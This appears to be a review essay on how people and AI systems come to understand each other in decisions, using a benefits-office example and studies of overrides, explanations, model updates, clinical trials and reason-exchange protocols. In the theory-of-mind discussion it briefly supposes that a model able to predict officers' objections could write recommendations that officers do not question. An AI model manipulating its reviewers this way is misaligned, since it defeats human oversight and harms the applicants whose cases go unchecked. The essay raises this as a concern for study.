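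In *Human-AI Co-Learning for Data-Driven AI*, Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2019) define mutual understanding between people and machines as the ability of each "to expect others and to be expected by others", and equate it with a shared mental model. A mental model is a person's working picture of what an AI can do and when it fails. "Shared" is a little misleading, because the person needs a picture of the AI and the AI needs some equivalent for the person, but the two need not look alike. Huang and colleagues also expect both pictures to go out of date as people and AI systems change. Their paper proposes a framework but does not test it.

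For the benefits office, mutual understanding can mean that the officer and the model can each anticipate, interpret and respond to the other's reasoning. To test this, the office could have the officer predict, before the recommendation appears, that the model will refuse the café worker and say why. Before the officer answers, the system would predict an override and the reason for it. The office would then check whether either of them handled the next seasonal worker differently. Prediction accuracy alone would be misleading, because if officers override 5 per cent of recommendations, a system that always predicts agreement is right 95 per cent of the time but anticipates no overrides.

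### How much an override can carry

Information theory puts a limit on what the model can learn from verdicts alone. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A more predictable answer carries less. If officers override 5 per cent of recommendations, the average information in a verdict is

−0.05 log₂ 0.05 − 0.95 log₂ 0.95 ≈ 0.22 + 0.07 ≈ 0.29 bits

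A thousand verdicts carry at most about 286 bits, the space a computer normally uses to store 36 characters of plain English text. A verdict adds less information if the model could already predict from the file that an override was likely.

The office can collect more information by asking officers for more detail when they override. The figures below assume that officers give a reason or make an edit only on the files they override, and that every option is equally common, so the figures are again maximums.

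| What the officer returns | For the café worker | Most it can carry per file |
|---|---|---|
| A verdict | Approve | 0.29 bits |
| A verdict and one of 20 reason codes | Approve: irregular income | 0.50 bits |
| A verdict and a change to one of ten fields, each with 12 possible new values | Approve: period changed from one month to 12 | 0.63 bits |
| A verdict and a written reason | Approve: seasonal work, so average over the year | No fixed limit |

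The model's recommendation is not much more informative to the officer. If the model recommends refusal for 30 per cent of applicants, the recommendation alone carries at most 0.88 bits of information.

Counting bits measures how much information could get through, but not how useful it is. From the edit in the table, a developer can see what the officer changed and could guess that it had to do with irregular work. The written reason is more informative because it also indicates which other applicants the correction applies to, such as fruit pickers and ski instructors. But the reason could be false, or a phrase the officer pastes into every file.

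*One-way Explainability Isn't The Message* (Srinivasan, Bain and Coiera, 2022) gives an example of how background knowledge can help a machine learn. The machine has to tell two kinds of points apart from their positions on a blank page. The points look almost random, and adding more makes the task harder. Then a geographer supplies a map of the world, which shows that all the points of one kind are port cities. The machine's accuracy rises from guesswork to 100 per cent, an improvement that another thousand labelled points would not have produced.

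Real gains from adding expert knowledge are smaller but common. Srinivasan and colleagues describe drug design experiments in which researchers gave neural networks about 100 definitions of chemical structures that chemists consider relevant. Across 73 datasets, the definitions improved one type of network on 71 and another type on 63. The benefit also depends on the system. In an older study, adding the same background knowledge made one system more accurate and another less accurate.

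### What training on overrides can recover

Developers can train a model on officers' decisions without asking for reasons. This works best when the file contains evidence of the reason for an override. For example, a café worker's bank statement might show high wages in summer and low wages in winter. A model trained on enough such statements marked "approve" could learn the pattern without being told that the work is seasonal.

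To learn from officers' verdicts how to correct a mistake, however, a model would need most of those verdicts to be right. Suppose 100 seasonal workers apply, the model would refuse them all, and officers overturn 40 of the refusals. A model trained to give the most common verdict will keep refusing seasonal workers, because 60 of the 100 examples are still labelled "refuse". If it also reports its confidence, training should lower that to about 60 per cent, and a routing rule would then send seasonal workers to an officer as doubtful cases. That would be useful, although the model still wouldn't have learned to assess seasonal work correctly. If only five seasonal workers applied each year, the model might not even learn to be less confident, whereas a developer could act on a single written reason.

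Overrides also include the officers' mistakes. The officers in the earlier accuracy example correct 40 errors in 1,000 recommendations and introduce 45, so more than half of their overrides are wrong. They also leave 60 of the model's errors in place, so their verdicts contain 105 errors, compared with 100 in the model's own recommendations. Training could still help if the officers' mistakes were scattered and their corrections concentrated on a few patterns, but the office can't assume this.

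Some reasons for an override are not in the file. If the officer phoned the café's owner to ask when it closes for the winter, the answer exists only in the officer's memory. The model may treat the override as noise, or it may link the override to a coincidental detail, such as an address in a seaside town. In the second case, it would start to approve applications from the town's dentists as well.

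A model can also get better at predicting what officers will do without improving their decisions. For example, a model trained on verdicts might learn that one officer is lenient on Fridays. This would improve its predictions but would not help applicants whose files arrive on other days.

### Explanations that nobody can answer

Most research on intelligibility has focused on getting the AI to explain itself. Donald Michie, a pioneer of machine learning, wanted more. Srinivasan and colleagues quote his account of a chess program that Kenneth Thompson of Bell Laboratories presented in 1977. The program defended with a king and rook against a king and queen, an ending the queen's side should win. Thompson had computed the best move for every possible position and stored the moves in a table. International Masters took the queen's side and could not win, because the program kept making moves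 they found bizarre, such as separating its king from its rook. They wanted to know its strategy, but the only answer was that the moves were in the table.

Michie then imagined two people supervising an automated factory or an air defence system that does something equally strange. They have to decide whether it has malfunctioned without any information from the system. Michie concluded that a system's decisions must be "not only scrutable but refutable".

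He also graded learning systems by what they give people (Mestha, Sathyanarayana and colleagues, 2024, *Multi-Turn Human–LLM Interaction Through the Lens of a Two-Way Intelligibility Protocol*). A weak system only improves its own performance. A strong one can also express what it has learned in a form people can follow, and an ultra-strong one can teach people to perform better. A benefits model that prints "income above the limit in July" might be strong, but it is ultra-strong only if its output makes officers better at deciding applications.

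Srinvasan and colleagues also consider the other direction. They propose four tests that rely on behaviour and avoid the question of what goes on inside a mind or a machine. Under these tests, information is intelligible to the recipient if they use it to do better or if they refute it.

| | Uses the explanation to do better | Refutes the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Officer, given the model's explanation | Starts to notice a kind of undeclared pension that the model keeps pointing out | Replies that July's wages are seasonal |
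| Model, given the officer's explanation | Stops recommending refusal for seasonal workers | Cites payslips showing that the applicant worked all winter |

Passing a test is meant to be enough to show that an explanation is intelligible, but failing one doesn't show that it is unintelligible, since an officer may understand the explanation and agree with it. The refutation tests are less reliable than Srinivasan and colleagues suggest, because people can also reject an explanation they have misread. An officer who took "income" to mean household income might refute the model's explanation without having understood it.

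An explanation from the AI helps only with the top row of the table. In one of Srinvasan and colleagues' examples, a radiologist assessed a system that diagnosed Covid-19 from chest X-rays and explained its reasons. The radiologist judged 13 of 30 explanations incomplete or incorrect. In one case, the system had ruled out Covid-19 without mentioning a cloudy area in the upper right lung that was consistent with the disease. In four of the 13 cases, the radiologist agreed with the diagnosis and objected only to the reasons, so a record of verdicts alone would have shown four agreements. The system could not use the radiologist's objections, because its developers had built the model once and it could not revise itself.

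PEIRS, an older and much simpler program that helped pathologists interpret laboratory results, did better. It consisted of rules and exceptions that a pathologist could read. A pathologist who disagreed with an interpretation added a new rule, so the program did not repeat that mistake. PEIRS was in routine use for about four years and accumulated some 2,000 rules this way. But its rules could use only the vocabulary its designers had given it at the start, so no rule could separate two kinds of case that looked identical in that vocabulary. And since every rule came from a pathologist, PEIRS could never suggest anything that pathologists did not already know.

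The experiments on joint performance also suggest that explanations alone are not enough. When Berger and colleagues re-examined the studies behind the 2024 meta-analysis, they found that people who received explanations but never learned the right answers did worse with the AI than the better of the two did alone (g = −0.31). When people got both, the estimate was positive (g = 0.30), but its margin of error included zero. As with their broader finding on feedback, the difference may have other causes. One plausible reading is that officers can't tell good explanations from bad ones until they have seen how some cases turned out.

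### When an update makes experience misleading

Officers who do find out how cases turn out can learn where the model fails. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) studies what happens to this knowledge when developers improve the model. In its example, a doctor has spent a year with a system that is 95 per cent accurate and has learned to trust it on elderly patients. The developers replace it with one that is 98 per cent accurate but makes its mistakes on elderly patients. The doctor, unaware of the change, keeps trusting the system on those patients.

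To test the effect, Bansal and colleagues built an online game in which people decided whether 150 objects were defective. An AI called Marvin made a recommendation for each. Players could accept it, earning 4 cents if Marvin was right and losing 16 if it was wrong, or work out the true answer for no reward. Marvin began at 80 per cent accuracy, so accepting every recommendation would earn nothing on average. Its mistakes followed a rule, such as failing on blue squares, and players could discover the rule only by playing.

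Halfway through, the researchers raised Marvin's accuracy from 80 to 85 per cent. Players did better after the update unless it introduced new kinds of error. In that case they did worse than if Marvin had not changed, because they had to relearn when it failed. This mattered because someone who knew exactly where the original Marvin failed could expect 3.2 cents per object, while someone who knew nothing about the improved version and accepted everything could expect 1 cent.

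The same could happen in the benefits office. Suppose the old model is right on 900 of 1,000 applications, and officers know its weaknesses so well that they catch all 100 errors. A new version is right on 940, but 30 of its 60 errors are on applications the old version got right. If officers keep checking only the kinds of application the old model got wrong, they will miss those 30. The office's accuracy would then fall from 100 to 97 per cent, even though the model's rose from 90 to 94.

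Bansal and colleagues measure this with a compatibility score, the share of the old version's right answers that the new version also gets right. Here it is 870 out of 900, or about 97 per cent. In their tests on predicting reoffending, deaths in hospital and unpaid loans, ordinary retraining gave scores between 40 and 76 per cent, although every new model was more accurate overall. Those updates were unusually large, with the training data growing from 200 examples to 5,000, so an office's routine updates should be less disruptive.

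The remedy they propose is to penalise new errors during training:

training loss = ordinary loss + λ × loss on the cases that the old version got right

A higher λ makes the new version more compatible but eventually less accurate. In the tests, developers could gain a fair amount of compatibility before accuracy fell much. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (Martinez, Gal and colleagues, 2020) fitted this loss function to individual users, since two people may rely on the same system for different things. This improved the trade-off by around 20 per cent on average and by up to 300 per cent for some users.

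An AI's errors are harder to learn in most jobs than Marvin's were in the game, where they followed a simple rule and players saw at once whether each decision was right. An officer may need months to discover that a new version misreads pensions, and it's possible that nobody will. It would be better for the developers to send a note listing what has changed than to leave officers to find out for themselves.

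### Physicians who saw the evidence

Immediate feedback doesn't always help, either. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) gave physicians a chance to discover from patients' outcomes that an AI system was wrong. In the first of two experiments, 105 physicians each treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly labelled half the patients highly sensitive to a new drug and half hardly sensitive. Physicians decided whether to give each patient the drug, then learned whether the patient recovered. The labels had no bearing on recovery, since 70 per cent of patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20 per cent without it.

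The physicians gave the drug to 89 per cent of the patients the AI labelled highly sensitive and 56 per cent of the others. Afterwards, they rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100. The correct rating was 50 for both groups, but the physicians' average ratings were 70 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 51 for the rest. Physicians who considered the AI reliable did not follow its labels significantly more than those who doubted it.

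In the second experiment, the drug had no effect, and 70 per cent of patients recovered with or without it. The 118 physicians still gave it to 78 per cent of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37 per cent of the others. They rated its effectiveness at 68 and 47 respectively, when the correct rating was zero.

Following the labels limited what the physicians could learn. In the first experiment, they withheld the drug from only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients on average, so they hardly saw how such patients fared without it. A benefits officer who always refuses applicants that a model labels as risky has the same problem. But missing comparisons can't fully explain the physicians' belief in the drug. In the second experiment, they left about 19 of the 30 other patients untreated, could see that most recovered anyway, and still thought the drug worked moderately well.

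Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that the physicians may have been sensible to defer. The physicians knew nothing about the disease, and doctors are trained to follow tested classifications unless there is a strong reason not to. Nobody told them whether this classification had been tested. This is a better defence of how they used the drug than of their ratings, which were about patients they had just treated.

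The players in Bansal and colleagues' game did learn, probably because of the feedback they received. They saw directly whether Marvin was right about each object. A physician couldn't tell from a single recovery that a label was wrong, because sensitive patients sometimes stay ill and others sometimes recover. The physicians had to compare rates across dozens of patients from memory. An office could spare its officers that arithmetic with a monthly table of how often the model's recommendations proved wrong for each type of applicant, which would be closer to the game's feedback.

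### Whether understanding improves results

Some people seem to work better with AI because they are good at judging what it knows. Riedl and Weidmann (2025), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analysed 667 people who solved reasoning problems with and without an AI assistant. They estimated each person's ability to solve problems alone and with AI, and found that the two abilities were distinct. People who were better at theory of mind, the ability to infer what others know and want, did better with the AI but no better alone.

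Riedl and Weidmann also found that the AI's answers improved when a user was paying more attention to its perspective, so the result is less likely to reflect only general differences in ability. This is still a correlation, and an easy problem might lead to both clearer messages and better answers. The assistants raised people's scores by 23 and 29 percentage points, but only compared with people working alone. Participants could also write whatever they liked to the assistant, while an officer who can only press one of two buttons has little use for skill at explaining things to an AI.

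This evidence covers only how people come to understand AI. The evidence on how AI comes to understand people is less encouraging. *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four techniques that raise language models' scores on written tests of theory of mind also make the models work better with people. On tasks with a definite goal, such as mathematics, coding and editing documents, none of the techniques gave a statistically significant improvement. GPT-4o's best result on a set of school and university questions was a rise from 83.2 to 83.4 per cent, and one technique made a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, significantly worse at physics.

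The techniques did help GPT-4o in counselling and emotional support, where inferring what someone feels is much of the job. But the gains were small, and users in a 100-person study often didn't notice them. The two models are old, and the goal-oriented tests used simulated users. The techniques may also have helped the models pass the written tests without making them any better at anticipating people. Gong and colleagues therefore leave open whether a model that could predict an officer's objections would produce better decisions. Such a model might just as easily use its predictions to write recommendations that officers don't question.

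### Whether a model has any understanding to share

Some philosophers would say that "mutual understanding" is the wrong phrase, because the AI doesn't understand anything. Razeghi (2026), in *Human–AI Co-Interpretation for Responsible AI*, makes a version of this argument from hermeneutics, the philosophy of interpretation. In the tradition of Hans-Georg Gadamer, people understand a text from within a history, a language and a community, and doing so may change how they see both the text and themselves. Razeghi cites Pinell, who argues that language models lack a grounding in the world, genuine understanding, a community of discourse and a historical tradition.

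Razeghi therefore reserves "understanding" for people and treats a model's outputs as "candidate readings" that somebody has to examine and adopt. People may mistake a fluent reading for a settled one. The benefits model's output that the café worker's income is above the limit depends on reading "income" as the wages received in one month. The rules also permit another reading, and the officer may never notice it. Razeghi wants systems to state which sources and assumptions a reading depends on, offer defensible alternatives and point to the passages that support each one.

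A functional reply is that the office needs only the abilities in the working definition. If the model predicts that the officer will object, identifies the season as the reason and handles the next seasonal worker correctly, the office has what it wanted, whatever else the model lacks. Srinvasan and colleagues' tests are functional in this way. In them, the map counts as intelligible to the machine because the machine used it to find the ports, regardless of whether the machine has any feelings about the sea.

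Clark and Brennan define grounding as reaching a mutual belief, so anyone who denies that models have beliefs must say that an officer and a model can't ground anything. The functional account has to replace the model's belief with evidence that the model has taken up the correction. This is a weaker notion of grounding, but an office can check that evidence, unlike belief.

Razeghi could accept the functional account of what models do and still object to the word "understanding", because the paper is mainly about who is accountable for an interpretation. A model that predicts every objection an officer would raise is still not accountable to the café worker for deciding that July's wages were typical. The disagreement matters most where the rules are unclear, because functional understanding is enough for tasks like adding up payslips.

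### A proof that a machine has checked

People can validate a result without understanding it, and mathematics offers an unusually clear example. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reports that Alpöge found the proof with Claude. It was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, after several independent checks, Lean's community certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

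A proof checker tests whether each step follows from definitions, axioms and earlier steps under fixed rules. Lean does this with a small trusted core of code, so people need to trust only that core, not the millions of lines it checks. They also have to confirm that the statement proved is the intended one, such as the Riemann hypothesis, but that statement is much shorter than the proof. The checker doesn't identify which steps contain the important ideas, because it can verify the proof without doing so.

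No person could have done this review. Reading the proof at one line a second, eight hours a day, would take 590 days, and nobody understands mathematics that fast. Even Alpöge, who guided the approach, said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

Two months earlier, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, including Terence Tao, had published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but called solving them only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. Harris (2026) had also written, in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*, that the primary goal of mathematics is to expand human understanding. In IMA's *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics*, Peter Scholze, another Fields medallist, had called human understanding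 the goal of mathematical research.

A proof of a famous conjecture used to be good evidence that somebody understood why the conjecture was true, because whoever wrote the proof had to understand it and could then teach it to others. A proof that nobody has read can be just as correct without anyone understanding why the conjecture is true.

A correct proof is still valuable even if nobody understands it, because the many results that mathematicians proved by assuming the Riemann hypothesis now hold. Understanding may also come later. According to Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by 25 November there was a version of only 76,000 lines, which computer checks also confirmed. Reading it at a line a second would take about 21 hours, so mathematicians can at least begin to look for the ideas in it.

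A benefits office can validate part of a decision without understanding it only if fixed rules settle that part. Software can check that twelve months of wages add up to less than the limit. But someone checking whether a job at a café is seasonal has to know what seasonal work is, and may need to call the café.

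## Arrangements in which people and AI exchange reasons

An officer who phones the café and learns that it closes for the winter has a good reason to approve the application, but most review screens have nowhere to record it. Several research groups have designed arrangements in which people and AI systems exchange reasons as well as verdicts, and a few have tested whether this improves decisions.

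### Four replies instead of two buttons

In *A Model for Intelligible Interaction Between Agents That Predict and Explain*, Baskar, Srinivasan and colleagues (2023) set out a protocol for exchanges between people and AI in which each message contains a prediction, an explanation and a tag. The tag shows how the sender's view compares with the message just received. Anyone can judge from the sequence of tags whether each side used what the other sent.

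Mestha and colleagues turned the protocol into working software. After the opening message, either side can reply with one of four tags:

| Tag | What it means | Example in the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Ratify | The sender agrees with both the decision and the reason | The officer confirms that the applicant qualifies because the work is seasonal |
| Revise | The sender disagreed with at least one of them and has changed its own answer | The model switches to approval after averaging the wages over a year |
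| Refute | The sender disagrees with at least one of them and keeps its own answer | The officer insists on approval and explains that the café closes in winter |
| Reject | The sender still disagrees with both after several messages | The officer gives up on a model that keeps citing July's wages |

The café worker's case would take five messages. The model opens with "refuse: July's wages are above the monthly limit". The officer refutes this with "approve: the work is seasonal, so average the wages over twelve months". The model recalculates and sends a revision, "approve: average income is below the limit". The officer ratifies the revision, then the model does too, and the session ends. A session also ends if either side rejects the other's message, or after ten messages.

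The protocol differs most from an ordinary review screen when the model is right for the wrong reason. Suppose the model recommends approval because it wrongly treats July's wages as a one-off payment. An officer who can only agree or disagree clicks "agree", and nobody discovers the mistake until the August wages arrive. Under the protocol, the officer has to refute the explanation even though the decision is correct. Baskar and colleagues call a machine "lucky" if its predictions happen to match the person's but its explanations are gibberish. An "obdurate" machine answers every refutation with its own, while a "compliant" one revises its answer until the person agrees.

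A session is intelligible to one side if that side ratifies or revises at least once and never rejects, and it is two-way intelligible if this is true of both sides. Three of the same researchers had earlier treated a refutation as evidence of understanding. Baskar and colleagues point out that someone may refute a mathematical proof without being able to follow it, so a session in which the person only refutes fails. When they applied this rule to the 30 chest X-rays a radiologist had assessed, only the 17 explanations the radiologist ratified passed.

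The rule measures whether each side acted on the other's message, not whether it should have. A model that accepted every objection would score perfectly, even if the officer had misread the regulations. The protocol rules this out by assuming that each side revises only when it expects the change to improve its performance. An office could check whether that expectation was correct only on files where it knows the right answer.

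Both sides also need the same standard for when two explanations agree. That standard is easy to define for explanations in formal logic, but in ordinary language someone has to decide whether "irregular income" and "seasonal work" are the same reason.

### Tests with a language model

Mestha and colleagues tried the protocol with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on diagnosing 20 chest X-rays and planning how to synthesise 20 drug molecules. The two sides communicated through a scheduler, which called on each in turn and stored every message in a shared database, according to *Beyond Message Passing* (2026), a survey of communication protocols for AI agents. In a benefits office, such a database would give an appeal panel the reasons behind a decision as well as the officer's signature.

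Nearly all the sessions were two-way intelligible. A database of radiologists' diagnoses and reports took the human's place in the X-ray sessions, and 19 of the 20 passed. A chemist from the research team took part in the 20 sessions on molecules, and 18 passed. Two chemists with different levels of training then repeated the molecule task, and 19 of one chemist's sessions and 17 of the other's passed.

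These figures are weaker evidence of exchanging reasons than they seem. In eight of the first chemist's sessions, the two sides agreed at once and had nothing to resolve. Another seven reached agreement after refutations and revisions, which is better evidence that the corrections had an effect. Influence also ran mainly from the person to the machine. The database could not change its answers, and no chemist revised an answer without also refuting the model at some point in the same session.

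The model's accuracy rose over the sessions with the database. But the researchers treated the database's answers as correct and let the model revise only if its accuracy on a separate set of cases improved. They dropped this check in the sessions with the two chemists, and found that the model could adopt a correction without performing better.

An officer could also make a refutation more specific. *Rationalize* (Dasgupta, Battula and colleagues, 2026) proposes feedback that names the faulty part of the reasoning, such as an assumption, a piece of evidence, an inference or a missing consequence. The officer would mark "July is a typical month" as a false assumption rather than reject the whole recommendation. The system would then have to show how it had changed, so that the officer could tell whether the correction had worked. Such feedback would help developers find the other seasonal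 workers, but nobody has yet tested the proposal.

### Doctors and a joint summary

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested a looser exchange with 70 American physicians, who had an hour to diagnose up to six written cases. They gave GPT-4 detailed instructions to analyse each case and then combine its analysis with the physician's. The combined summary listed each possible diagnosis, showed whether it came from the physician, the AI or both, and critiqued it against the evidence. Physicians could then question the system or argue with it.

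The trial randomly assigned physicians to one of two orders. In the AI-first group, 27 physicians saw the AI's analysis before giving their own and could ask for the summary afterwards. The AI-second order, a form of cognitive forcing, had 43 physicians answer first, using ordinary resources such as PubMed and Google. They then pasted their answers into the system, read its analysis and summary, and either changed or kept their answers.

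| Who answered | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with ordinary resources | 75% |
| Physicians with AI second | 82% |
| Physicians with AI first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% in the results, 90% in the abstract |

The higher figure for the AI alone is probably the median, which the paper's discussion section gives as 89.5 per cent. On either figure, physicians with AI did better than physicians without it but no better than the AI alone. The differences between the AI and the two assisted groups were not statistically significant, so the trial shows that AI helped physicians, but not that physicians with AI outperform the AI alone.

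Answering first did not help physicians overall, and the three-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance. On the decisions that matter most to a patient, the final diagnosis and the next steps, the AI-first group scored 8.9 percentage points higher (95 per cent confidence interval 1.1 to 16). This may be because the AI alone outscored unaided physicians, so anything that moved their answers towards the AI's would tend to raise their scores. Moving towards a weaker system's answers might lower them.

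After consulting the system, the AI-second group scored higher than on their first answers for the final diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and lower in 12, or 8 per cent. Most of the drops were one point out of four. Everett and colleagues note that a hospital would need to know how often such drops harm patients before adopting the system.

The physicians' answers also influenced the AI, so its second opinions often repeated part of the physicians' own. The researchers had told the system to analyse each case independently before considering what the physician had written. They then compared 29 cases from each group. When the AI had already received the physician's answers, the list it was supposed to produce independently included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48 per cent of cases, compared with 3 per cent when it had not.

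A benefits office could avoid this problem more easily than the trial did. Its model can assess an application before any officer opens the file, and the office can store that assessment where neither the officer nor the model can change it. The officer would then record a decision and a reason before the system compares them with the model's assessment. If either the officer or the model sees the other's answer before giving its own, their agreement is weaker evidence that the answer is right.

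### Where the physicians' gain came from

Everett and colleagues concluded that physicians gained more in their trial than in an earlier one because the new system supported collaboration. They based this on a comparison with Goh and colleagues' trial of 50 physicians, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024). In that trial, physicians who could use a plain chatbot did not score significantly higher than those who could not, although Sánchez reports that the chatbot alone had a median of 92 per cent. Both trials used the same cases and scoring scheme, and the AI alone and the unaided physicians scored about the same in each.

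That comparison is between two trials held at different times, with different physicians and graders. In the earlier trial, 32 per cent of participants had never used generative AI, compared with 8 per cent in the later one. The later trial had no group using a plain chatbot and no separate group working without AI. The 75 per cent baseline comes from the AI-second group's first answers, so part of that group's improvement may have come from a second look at the case.

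Even if the design caused the gain, mutual understanding may have contributed little to it. The simplest explanation is that the physicians improved because they saw a good answer. The new system always produced a full analysis with five ranked diagnoses and seven next steps, whereas physicians with the plain chatbot had to know what to ask. The AI-first group, for whom the summary was optional, scored at least as well as the AI-second group. In the AI-second group, 14 of the 43 physicians never discussed a case with the system, yet all 14 changed some of their answers after reading its analysis.

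A plain chatbot can also help physicians decide how to manage patients. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, another randomised trial, 92 physicians, half of them given GPT-4, described how they would manage patients in five written cases. According to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher and spent about two minutes longer on each case. This gain is close to the 6.8 points in Everett and colleagues' AI-second group, and it required no joint summary.

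To isolate the effect of exchanging reasons, researchers would have to give every physician the same AI analysis and randomly choose which ones also received the summary and discussion. Discussion seems to help in some cases. One physician pointed out that the system had described a patient with a temperature of 99.6°F as having a fever, although the case did not say so, and the system accepted the correction. But the trial did not measure how often such exchanges improved the diagnosis.

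### When the AI checks the clinician

At Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, clinicians examine patients and make the decisions, and a system called AI Consult checks their work. This reversal of the usual roles is called AI-in-the-loop. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of the system over 39,849 visits to 15 clinics, with roughly half of the 106 clinicians randomly assigned to use it.

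AI Consult, which ran on GPT-4o, reviewed the patient's record each time the clinician finished an important section, such as the diagnosis or the prescription. A green tick meant it had found no concern. A yellow bell came with advice that the clinician could ignore. A red alert came with a reason and a suggested action, and the clinician had to acknowledge it before continuing but could still leave the decision unchanged.

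A panel of 108 physicians rated a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the system. They found 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had it. Korom and colleagues estimated that the system prevented one treatment error for every 13.9 visits. Together, the two treatment figures imply that raters found treatment errors in more than half of visits without the system and in nearly half of visits with it.

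Patients in the AI group did not clearly fare better. In follow-up calls, 3.8 per cent of them said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 per cent of the other group, but the difference was not statistically significant. The calls reached fewer than two in five patients. Raters judged the written records, so some of the apparent improvement may reflect fuller notes. The largest reduction, 32 per cent, was in history-taking errors, a category that depends heavily on what the clinician writes down. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study, selected the raters and took part in the analysis.

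At first, clinicians often ignored the red alerts. The system also ran for the comparison group without showing them alerts, so Penda could count the serious alerts those clinicians would have left unresolved. After a month, clinicians who could see the alerts left only slightly fewer unresolved than the comparison group. Penda then appointed colleagues to coach them, discussed real cases in training sessions and told each clinician how they compared with their peers. The share of unresolved alerts fell substantially. Other offices may also find that providing a good second opinion is not enough, although pressure to clear alerts could also make clinicians accept wrong ones.

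Clinicians may have learned from the system too. The share of visits in the AI group that triggered a red alert at the first check fell from 45 to 35 per cent during the study. Korom and colleagues take this as a sign that clinicians had learned to avoid the errors. Clinicians may also have learned what to write to avoid an alert, which would only partly overlap with avoiding errors.

A check of this kind suits a busy benefits office because it interrupts only when the model's answer differs from the officer's. An officer would decide the café worker's application before seeing the model's answer, and the model would flag a problem only if, say, the officer had left August out of the average. However, a green tick for agreement might encourage officers to stop looking for errors that the model had also missed.

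The AI at Penda gave reasons, but a clinician who disagreed with an alert only had to acknowledge it. Korom and colleagues point out that an unresolved alert could mean the clinician had not seen it, had not read it, or had deliberately decided against it. If clinicians were asked for a short reason in the last case, Penda could tell good objections from neglect and use the objections to correct the system.

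### When both partners are simulated

Some researchers want people and AI to adapt to each other continuously, without an organisation in between. Li and Song (2025) tested this idea in *Co-Alignment* with a simulated game on an eight-by-eight grid. An AI had to reach a goal but could see only the nine squares around it. Its partner could see the whole map and sent short messages, such as a direction or a number of steps. Both could change how they used the messages.

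Pairs in which both sides adapted reached the goal 85.5 per cent of the time, compared with 70.3 per cent when only the AI adapted. But the study had no human subjects, and a program imitated the person in each pair. The version in which only the AI adapted also lacked the components that developed a shared code, matched the two sides' internal representations, and gave the partner guidance. Any of these differences might have produced the improvement.

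Other results in the same paper are hard to reconcile with the main result of 85.5 per cent. When Li and Song varied the system's settings and components, the best version succeeded only 15.6 per cent of the time, far below even the weaker version in the main comparison. Until someone explains the gap, the main result is poor evidence for mutual adaptation, even between programs.

The method also depends on something that an office could not do with real officers. During training, Li and Song limit how far each side may move from its original behaviour by adding a penalty:

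penalty = λ<sub>A</sub> × the AI's change beyond its limit + λ<sub>H</sub> × the partner's change beyond its limit

The weights λ<sub>A</sub> and λ<sub>H</sub> rise when a side exceeds its limit. Programmers can calculate how much a simulated partner has changed and restrain it, but an office has no such measure of how much a year of working with the model has shifted an officer's judgement. Li and Song acknowledge that their limits do not settle the ethical question of how much influence AI should have on people.

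### Tool or partner

Ben Shneiderman prefers not to treat AI as a partner. His alternative, as Tong describes it, is the "supertool", which combines high automation with high human control. The two can coexist, though designers often assume that more of one means less of the other. A digital camera, for example, adjusts light and steadies the image automatically while the photographer decides what to photograph and how it should look. Shneiderman objects to calling AI a teammate because the word suggests shared agency and so obscures who is responsible. A supertool for the benefits office might add up the café worker's wages over any period the officer chose, without recommending a decision.

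Koon (2025) makes a similar case in *A Beautiful Mind*, starting from human reasoning. Koon fears that people will defer to AI because life is becoming more complex, machines are getting better at solving problems, and nobody can follow how the machines reach their answers. An office might then measure success by whatever the model does well, such as speed, and lose sight of what it leaves out. Koon's remedy includes "pre-conclusive" tools, which help with the reasoning but leave the conclusion to the person. They would let an officer test explanations, compare trade-offs and see the evidence for and against each option.

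The fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues gives this some support, since people benefited from seeing an AI's evidence without its verdict. But Koon also calls for people and AI to work on a task together, each improving the other's performance, and says this may require a common mental model. This is close to what advocates of partnership want, except that in Koon's proposal the person always directs the work.

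Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *AI as Part of Self*, argue that directing the work is no longer enough to keep control, because AI increasingly influences what people notice and which options they consider before they begin to deliberate. An officer who decides freely between two readings of "income" may never learn that the model left out a third. Gutoreva and colleagues therefore want designers to treat the person and the AI as a single thinking system in which each regulates the other. People would set goals and make value judgements, and the AI would find patterns and explore alternatives.

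They answer the objection that AI has no real intentions by saying that their claim concerns only how people and AI affect each other's behaviour. They answer the objection that people and AI adapt too differently to coordinate by arguing that people often coordinate well despite contributing unequally. They also admit that nobody has directly validated their framework or found a reliable way to measure its main concepts.

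Their account fits a personal assistant better than a benefits model. The office chooses the model, a company may maintain it, and an officer can't reshape it the way people rearrange their own notes. A refused applicant also needs an officer who can judge the model's output independently and say that it was wrong. Treating the officer and the model as one mind might explain how a mistake arose, but it would make independent judgment harder.

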